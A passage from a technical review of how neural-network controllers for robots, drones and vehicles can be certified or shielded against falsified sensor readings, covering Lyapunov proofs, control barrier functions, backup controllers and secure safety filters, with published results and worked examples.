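They tested it on a cart that balances a pole, using linear equations with four state variables and a three-layer network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The attacker could falsify only the angle of the pole. The older method could certify the loop for errors of up to 0.014 degrees in the reading. The new one reached 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as much, while guaranteeing that the pole stays within 0.7 degrees of upright. The comparison favoured the older method, because Wang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only underestimate it. But 0.074 degrees is still very small, and a sensor with a normal error of 0.1 degrees would exceed it without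 any attack.

The comparison with random simulation used a budget of 0.07 degrees. In a million steps with random false readings, the pole never moved more than 0.073 degrees from upright. Wang and colleagues then used the time-reversal method from the first section to design an attack that pushed in rhythm with the loop's natural swing. It moved the pole 0.44 degrees within 50 seconds. The worst case therefore lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, at least six times the largest movement in the random test.

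### Restricting the network to stabilising actions

A check on a finished controller may fail, and the designer then has to train another one. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, avoid this by building the guarantee into the network, so that it holds whatever the weights are. Their main model describes how the state changes in continuous time:

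dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

Here w stands for both outside disturbances and errors in the model. The method has three steps.

1. Solve a standard optimisation problem for a linear controller and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx that proves it stable under every permitted w.
2. In each state, find the set of actions for which dV/dt ≤ −αV under every permitted w. The number α sets how fast V has to fall.
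3. Replace the network's proposed action with the nearest action in that set.

The set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action. (The next section covers shields and barrier functions, which also constrain actions at run time.)

Suppose a plant has one state variable, x, that follows dx/dt = x + u + w, where w is at most half the size of x. With V = x² and α = 1, the permitted actions at x = 1 are those with u ≤ −2. If the network outputs −3, the plant receives −3, but if it outputs −1.5, the plant receives −2. This replacement step is part of the network during training, so the network learns to choose well among the permitted actions.

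Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated plants. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over 50 episodes, first under normal conditions and then under a disturbance optimised to do as much harm as possible. Adversarial training here means Pinto and colleagues' method, in which an opponent pushes the plant.

| Plant (state variables) | Ordinary PPO | Adversarial training | Robust linear controller | PPO with restricted actions |
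|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 (5) | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 33 / 2321 |
| Synthetic 2 (5) | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole (4) | 7.2 / 172 | 8.3 / 41 | 10.2 / 42 | 8.4 / 16 |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 7.7 / 138 | 12.2 / 63 | 13.8 / 65 | 8.3 / 27 |
| Microgrid (3) | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.2 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.9 |

The restricted network never became unstable, and under normal conditions it beat the robust linear controller on every plant. Its results under attack were mixed. On the microgrid, a small power network, the network's loss was nine times the linear controller's and four times that of adversarial training. The guarantee makes V fall at least at a minimum rate, but it does not directly limit the loss the designer cares about.

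The guarantee also holds throughout training, which matters if the designer trains on a real machine, but enforcing it takes more computing time. On the quadrotor, a simple formula gives the nearest permitted action, and training took 159 minutes instead of 131. On the cart-pole, finding that action means solving an optimisation problem at each step, and training took 690 minutes instead of 87.

The guarantee does not cover false readings, because the network calculates the permitted actions from the state it receives, and a false state leads to the wrong set. If the plant with one state variable is at x = 1 and the attacker reports 0.5, the method permits u = −1, and under the largest permitted disturbance x grows instead of shrinking. Treating the false reading as part of w does not solve the problem in general, because the limit on w shrinks to zero as the plant comes to rest and the attacker's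 budget does not.

The limits on w were not fully rigorous either. For the cart-pole and quadrotor, w had to cover the error from replacing the true equations with linear ones. Donti and colleagues measured this error on a grid of points and acknowledged that the resulting limits may be slightly inexact. For the microgrid, they drew the matrix C at random. The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas the simulated controllers acted every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds.

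### Certificates trained with the controller

A quadratic V suits nearly linear plants. For other plants, designers now often represent V with a second neural network and train it together with the controller. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) aim for the largest possible region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the plant returns to rest.

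The first stage trains both networks on states inside and outside the current estimate of this region, and extends the training area as the estimate grows. The second stage searches for states where V does not fall and retrains on them. The verification program α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that V falls at every state between an inner and an outer level of V. If it succeeds, every trajectory that starts within the outer level enters the inner one and stays there.

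Verification time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On six problems with two variables, verification took about 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, an older program, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On a cart-pole with four variables, verification took 21 hours, and dReal gave no answer. On a quadrotor with six variables, it took 58 hours and proved only that one set is invariant, not that the quadrotor returns to rest.

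Li and colleagues had no proof for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They simulated over a million trajectories, and all of them returned to rest, but longer searches often still found states where V did not fall. The cart-pole attack showed that a million random trials can miss a severe worst case.

All these proofs assume an exact model, accurate readings and no disturbance. To cover false readings, the program would have to check every combination of a true state and a permitted false reading. If the attacker can reach every sensor, this doubles the number of variables, so the four-variable cart-pole would become an eight-variable problem. The times rose so much between two and six variables that eight looks infeasible with the same method.

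### Certificates for controllers that already exist

Sometimes a good controller makes V rise before it falls. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth several times to build up speed before it can reach the top, so it moves away from its goal on the way there. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps is lower than V now:

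(1/M) × [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x), where the weights σ are not negative and average at least 1.

For example, let V be 10 now, 12 after one step and 7 after two. The ordinary condition fails because V rises at the first step. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of the two later values is 8, which is below 10, so the new condition holds. Long and colleagues construct V by adding a correction from another network to the value estimate that reinforcement learning has already produced.

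They applied this to trained controllers for a pendulum, with M = 15, and a cart-pole, with M = 20. The condition held in all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. This is strong evidence about typical states but not a proof. Even if the samples are independent, a million successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. An attacker could try to steer the plant into the states where the condition fails.

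Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs for controllers that they trained together with V, on plants with up to six state variables and with fixed weights. Looking three steps ahead instead of one doubled the certified region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only 10 per cent for a quadrotor, and verification took longer. Because V may rise for a few steps, the sets V(x) ≤ c are no longer invariant. The verification therefore also checks that the plant stays inside a larger box during those steps, and this box has to fit inside the safe set. Like Li and colleagues, they assume no disturbances or false readings.

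### Training for a simpler proof

A proof can fail for a safe controller because the bounds are too loose. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train the controller so that a fast, approximate method is enough to verify it. At each training step, they calculate a box for each future moment that contains every state the plant could reach at that moment. They then adjust the network so that the boxes avoid obstacles, approach the goal and stay small. Two of their controllers drove a simulated vehicle almost identically, but the one trained with more weight on small boxes had much tighter boxes.

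If the box for one time step lies inside the box for the previous step, the earlier box is an invariant set. Chaudhury and colleagues found such a set for a vehicle with three state variables. The set was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit across, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it. They also showed that a quadrotor with six state variables reaches its goal in 20 steps without hitting either of two obstacles. In both cases, the only uncertainty was where the machine started.

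The table compares what each method has proved.

| Work | Largest plant with a proof | What the proof shows | False readings | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linearised cart-pole, 4 variables | The pole stays within a limit forever | Yes | Yes |
| Donti and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 variables | Return to rest | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 variables | One invariant set | No | No |
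| Long and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 variables | Return to rest | No | No |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 variables | No collision within 20 steps | No | No |

Only the oldest of the five covers the observation attacks described in the earlier sections. The heuristic defences ran on robots such as the Ant, which has 111 readings, and the Humanoid, which has 376.

### When the plant differs from the model

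The proof for the balancing robot assumed that a is 1.1. As the first section showed, a true value of 1.15 doubles the worst displacement, here to 1.2 degrees, which is outside the safe set. The calculation is correct for a value of 1.1, but it doesn't apply to this robot. An attacker who reports the lean as 0.3 degrees too small at every step pushes the robot past 1 degree after 35 steps.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the error. Without an attacker, the true robot's lean shrinks by a twentieth at each step instead of a tenth, so the robot still returns to upright, but more slowly. The proof holds for any a from −0.74 to 1.14, so the engineer can underestimate a by at most 0.04. Stating this range with the result lets others check whether the proof applies to their robot.

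Model-based proofs remove most of the guesswork about the attacker, because the designer has to choose an attack budget but not a method of attack. But they require equations for the plant and a limit on the error in those equations, and none of the heuristic defences needs both. ATLA, for example, needs only a simulator that it can run many times.

A heuristic defence trained in simulation also depends on a model, because a simulator is one. If the real robot reacts differently from the simulated one, the hardened controller may fail, and its designer has no stated range of error to check. A proof at least makes its assumption about model error explicit. But a heuristic defence can use a simulator of almost any complexity, while proofs so far only work for plants with few variables.

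### Widening or learning the margin of error

Designers who doubt the model's accuracy can widen its margin of error, and the proof then covers every plant within that margin. For the balancing robot, this means choosing a gain k that keeps the lean within 1 degree for every a in a chosen range. The table gives the lowest such gain. The last column shows how much the lean varies under random sensor errors of up to 0.3 degrees if the true a is 1.1.

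| Range allowed for a | Lowest gain k with a proof | Standard deviation of the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 to 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.08 degrees |
| 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 degrees |
| 0.80 to 1.40 | 0.57 | 0.12 degrees |
| 0.43 to 1.77 | 1.10 | 0.19 degrees |

The moderate margin in the second row covers the true value of 1.15 with hardly any extra movement. The widest range more than doubles the movement in normal use and makes the motors react 5.5 times as strongly to each reading. If the range extends any further on both sides of 1.1, no gain of this kind has a proof that the loop stays in the safe set.

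The guarantee reduced normal performance more in the experiments of Donti and colleagues. Without an attack, the robust linear controller had a loss of 10.2 on the cart-pole and 13.8 on the quadrotor, compared with 3.6 and 2.5 for the best unrestricted networks. The restricted PPO network fell in between, at 8.4 and 8.3. Those unrestricted networks did far worse or became unstable under attack, so whether the guarantee is worth the higher normal loss depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

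The designer can also learn the model and its margin from data. Wang and colleagues ran a simulated cart-pole with random commands and fitted linear equations to the recordings. They refitted the equations to 100 resampled versions of the data and took the largest deviation as the margin. The margin was wide and the certified budget small when there were few recordings, but with 100 recordings of 30 steps each, about one minute of driving, the result was close to that for the true linear model.

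A margin learned this way holds only with high probability, so the certificate does too. Resampling shows how much the fitted equations vary with the data, but it can miss an error that all the fits share, such as fitting a straight line to a curved response. The recordings also have to come from a machine that nobody is attacking, because false readings would distort the model. If the machine changes later, for example because someone mounts a heavier camera on the balancing robot, the engineer has to measure it again and repeat the proof.

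## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

The proofs in the previous section had to bound everything a neural network might do, which limited them to plants with few variables. A shield makes such bounds unnecessary by checking each action before it reaches the motors and replacing any that fails with a safer one. The guarantee then depends on the check rather than the policy, so the policy can be any network.

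### Shields computed from a model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a tool that computes a shield from a model of the plant before training starts. The model lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state, and the designer marks some states as unsafe. For each action a in each state s, the tool calculates

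risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′).

The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. It can hide riskier actions from the policy, or let the policy choose freely and replace any action that exceeds the threshold.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, but risk can accumulate over an episode. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that with a threshold of λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and has at least one allowed action at every step. With λ at 1 per cent, the bound is 63 per cent after 100 steps, and with λ at 0.1 per cent it is about 10 per cent.

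Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on small grids. In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal across slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent kept it away from the edge, and it fell in only a few times. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but fell into the lava throughout training.

The second experiment added an adversary that could catch the agent. The shield's calculation assumes that the adversary always makes the most harmful move, and the threshold was zero, so the guarantee covers an adversary that pursues the agent. But the adversary in the experiment only patrolled a fixed route, so the shield was not tested against a pursuer. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. These results show that a shield can make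 learning easier.

The tool stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The shield then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive number. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all, so the plant cannot leave.

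For a plant that follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is linear in the command u. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) gives the standard way to use it. If the policy proposes u₀, the shield solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The solution is the allowed command closest to the proposed one. Engineers call this kind of shield a safety filter.

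Suppose a vehicle must stay 2 m from a wall. Let x be its distance from the wall and u its speed towards the wall, so dx/dt = −u. With h = x − 2 and α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ x − 2.

At 2.5 m from the wall, the vehicle may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. The filter leaves a policy command of 0.3 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. At 2 m from the wall, the vehicle has to stop.

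This vehicle can change its speed instantly, which a real one cannot. At 5 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 3.1 m to stop. If it is 2.5 m from the wall, h is still positive, but no command can keep it from crossing the limit. The designer therefore has to include the stopping distance in h, for example h = x − 2 − v²/8, where v is the speed. More generally, the designer has to choose h so that the vehicle has at least one suitable command in every state that the filter treats as safe.

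### Switching to a backup controller

Braking can also serve as a backup controller, which takes over when the policy's action fails the check. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a given point on the track. Every T seconds, the policy chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. The shield allows acceleration at speed v only if the train could accelerate for T seconds and still stop in time:

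vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ distance left.

For example, let the speed be 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 second. Accelerating requires 230 m of free track, while braking immediately requires 200 m. If the policy selects acceleration with 220 m left, the shield brakes instead.

The designer proves that this rule keeps the train within an invariant set and that every state in the set has at least one allowed action. The proof covers every policy, but it assumes the true braking rate is known. Feng and colleagues therefore model the actual acceleration as θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious limits on both and tightens them as measurements arrive. The designer proves the rule once for all possible limits, so the shield only has to insert the updated limits while the train is running.

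The measurements contain random noise with a known standard deviation σ. For a failure probability of one in 100 million, a single measurement needs a safety margin of 5.6σ, but the average of 100 needs only 0.56σ. The failure probabilities of all the estimates must add up to no more than a set limit, such as one in a million. The main theorem is that the train stays safe with a probability of at least 1 minus this limit. To prevent cherry-picking, the program that decides which measurements to combine has no access to their values.

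An attacker can defeat this scheme because averaging does not remove a constant false offset. If the train can brake at only 0.8 m/s² but false measurements give 1 m/s², the shield allows 200 m for stopping from 20 m/s, when the train needs 250 m. The theorem also assumes that the shield has the train's true position and speed. It therefore covers an unreliable policy and random noise, but not falsified sensor readings.

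### A learned detector and a learned backup

Robots such as the Ant have no simple formula for a safe stop. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, therefore learned both the check and the backup from simulations. (Some of the same researchers later built the denoiser described in an earlier section.)

1. An attack searches for small changes to the robot's true state that make the original controller fail later in the episode. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial on the basis of the earlier ones.
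2. A detector learns to distinguish the states in failed episodes from those in safe ones.
3. A backup policy learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for reaching states that the detector considers safe and for staying far from the safety limits.
4. In use, the original controller acts until the detector flags a state, and the backup acts for as long as the detector flags the states that follow.

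The method does not require equations for the plant or access to the original controller's weights, and it does not retrain that controller. But it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The detector also has to fit the controller, because only 13 per cent of the states that broke one Hopper controller also broke another one trained with a different algorithm.

Xiong and colleagues tested 20 controllers for four walking robots, a pendulum, lines of cars, a helicopter and an F-16 aircraft. The walking robots had to stay upright, for example, and the aircraft within its flight limits. The table shows a selection. The middle column gives the share of attacks on the original controller that the shield stopped. The last column gives the reduction in unsafe states found by new attacks on the shielded controller.

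| Controller | Attacks on the original that the shield stopped | Reduction in unsafe states under a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| HalfCheetah (DDPG) | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Ant (A2C) | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Ant (SAC) | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| F-16 (PPO) | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum (DDPG) | 100% | 100% |

The protection worked well against new attacks on the aircraft and the simpler plants, but much less well on some walking robots. On the Humanoid, the new attack still found about 77 per cent as many unsafe states as before, although a designer who looked only at the middle column would have thought the problem almost solved.

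The shields reduced the return by about 6 per cent on average. A more cautious detector did not always help. On the Ant, it stopped more attacks but greatly reduced the return. On the Hopper and the Humanoid, too many interventions made the robots less safe, because the backup had learned to rescue the original controller but had not learned to walk by itself.

Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the shield guarantees safety. No action can save a robot that is already certain to fall, and the detector may be inaccurate on states unlike those in its training data. The attack physically moves the robot, as a bump in the ground would, and the shield receives the new state correctly. The results therefore provide no evidence that the shield protects against false readings.

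### When the shield reads the same false sensor

A shield that reads a corrupted sensor checks actions for the wrong state, as do the restricted networks of Donti and colleagues. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reads 2.5 m and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 1 m. The true distance may then be 1.5 m, which is already too close. The filter calculates a limit of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and allows the vehicle to approach the wall at 0.5 m/s. At the true distance, the same rule would make it back away at 0.5 m/s. Nothing looks wrong, because the model is correct and the filter has solved its problem exactly.

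If the attacker adds 1 m to every reading, the filter allows speeds of up to x − 1, and the vehicle can get as close as 1 m to the wall. The filter still limits the damage, because the safety limit moves only by the size of the false offset. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims for a version of this, with a filter meant to protect the original safe set when the error is small and a somewhat larger set when the error is larger. This helps only if the larger set is acceptable, and an attacker who controls a GPS signal may be able to shift the measured position by any amount.

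An engineer could give the shield its own sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If that is impossible, the shield has to allow for error in the sensor readings it receives.

### Demanding safety for every possible state

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires a command that is safe in every state consistent with the estimate. If the vehicle's sensor reads y, the true distance lies between y − 1 and y + 1. The smallest distance gives the strictest limit:

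u ≤ (y − 1) − 2 = y − 3.

The vehicle must therefore stop when the reading is 3 m. An attacker within the budget can make the reading y at most x + 1, so the speed is at most x − 2 and the vehicle never comes closer than 2 m.

This restricts the vehicle even when nobody is attacking. It now stops 3 m from the wall, so it can never reach a charging point 2.5 m from the wall. An attacker can also report distances that are 1 m too short, which keeps the vehicle 4 m away, where it is safe but may be unable to do its job.

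Sometimes the filter allows no command. Suppose the vehicle is in a corridor 5 m wide and must stay 2 m from both walls. If the sensor reads 2.5 m, the vehicle could be as close as 1.5 m to either wall. The filter therefore requires it to move away from both walls at 0.5 m/s, which is impossible. This attacker raises the minimum corridor width from 4 m to 6 m.

The balancing robot shows that a shield's drawbacks can also be small. The robot's lean x follows x′ = 1.1x + u, where u is the command. It must never exceed 1 degree, and the attacker can falsify it by 0.3 degrees. If the reading is y, any command within 0.67 of −1.1y keeps the next lean within the limit for every possible true lean. The shield corrects any command outside this range, so it makes even the network with a large nonlinear remainder safe, for which the proof in the previous section failed. Safe commands exist as long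 as the attacker can falsify the lean by no more than 0.91 degrees. If the coefficient may be as high as 1.15 instead of 1.1, narrowing the range to 0.62 is enough.

The guarantee depends on a trusted bound on the error. If the attacker can shift the vehicle's reading by 1.5 m instead of 1 m, the vehicle can get within 1.5 m of the wall despite the repair.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined this approach with backup controllers in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* and tested the result on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts where a backup controller would take the plant from its estimated state, and requires the prediction to stay within the safe set by a margin that covers the estimation error. The paper proves that a safe controller then exists, even with limits on the size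 of the commands.

### A drone with one corrupted sensor

If an attacker can change one sensor by any amount, no fixed margin is large enough. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) use redundant sensors instead in *Secure Safety Filter*. They first tested an ordinary safety filter on a drone that had to stay inside a square. The drone had two copies of each position and velocity reading, and the attack falsified one copy of one position reading.

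| False position reading | Simulated drone, limit 6 m from the centre | Real drone, limit 3 m from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value | Left the square (2 m) | Left the square (2.5 m) |
| True value multiplied by a constant | Left the square (0.2) | Left the square (0.25) |
| Constant offset | Stayed inside (0.5 m) | Left the square (1.5 m) |
| Random noise, standard deviation | Stayed inside (0.5 m) | Stayed inside (0.75 m) |

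The improved filter assumes that at most s sensors are corrupted, but these could be any of the sensors. For each possible set of uncorrupted sensors, it looks for a state that matches their recent readings and the commands, allowing for normal noise. It then changes the proposed command as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for all of these states.

A safety filter needs less sensor redundancy than a method that recovers the true state. If an attacker can corrupt up to s sensors, the method of Fawzi and colleagues requires the state to stay observable after removing any 2s sensors, while that of Tan and colleagues requires this only after removing any s. For example, when one of two position sensors is false and their readings disagree, the filter cannot tell which is correct, but it can look for a command that is safe at both positions.

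With the improved filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route under all the attacks that had driven it out. In the real flight with a constant offset, it kept further from one side than necessary. The flight test was easier than a real attack would be, because the attack took place in software and the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, not the output of an independent sensor with different errors.

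The filter needs a linear model of the drone. Tan and colleagues used a simple model of how the drone follows velocity commands and left the rest to the autopilot. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants. The number of sensor sets also grows quickly, from 8 when one of eight sensors is corrupted to over 52,000 when four of 35 are. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) looks for faster ways to enforce the same condition.

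### Shields for learned perception

When a neural network estimates the state from a camera image, its largest possible error may be unknown. Scarbro and colleagues measure how often the network is wrong on a set of test images. They then make the network output a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

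In a simulation, an aircraft had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the chosen probability made the aircraft leave the taxiway less often, but it also enlarged the sets, so there was more often no action that the shield could allow. The aircraft completed more runs than with an ordinary shield at 95 per cent, but fewer at 99 per cent and above because it got stuck so often.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) relaxes the requirement that an action be safe in every possible state. Its shield uses the history of actions and observations to calculate how likely each state is. An action has to be safe with at least a chosen probability under every set of state probabilities that fits the history.

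Both methods treat perception errors as random, and the 95 per cent figure holds only if future images resemble the test images. An attacker who chooses the image can make the network wrong every time, so neither method replaces a bound on what the attacker can do.

### When no action passes the check

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists two open problems for strict safety filters. The optimisation may have no solution, or the filter may keep the plant safe but stuck, as with the charging point. The designs in this section respond differently when no safe action is available.

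| Design | What happens when no action passes |
|---|---|
| TempestPy | The shield allows the least risky actions, without a guarantee |
| Shield for the taxiing aircraft | The run ends, though a real aircraft could stop or alert a person |
| Shield for the train | A proof rules this out if the model and its limits are correct |
| Improved drone filter | The drone receives a command to stop moving |

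The drone filter's guarantee holds only if the optimisation always has a solution, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify in general. They also point out that some attacks leave the plant at risk whatever command it receives.

None of these designs requires retraining the policy, though Xiong and colleagues have to train a detector and a backup for each controller. Instead, the designer needs a model of the plant, a safe backup and an error bound that holds under attack. The backup is easiest to find for machines that can safely stop, such as a drone that can hover or a train that can brake. The balancing robot falls over if its motors stop, so its backup has to keep it balanced, using a reading of the lean that the attacker cannot falsify by too much.
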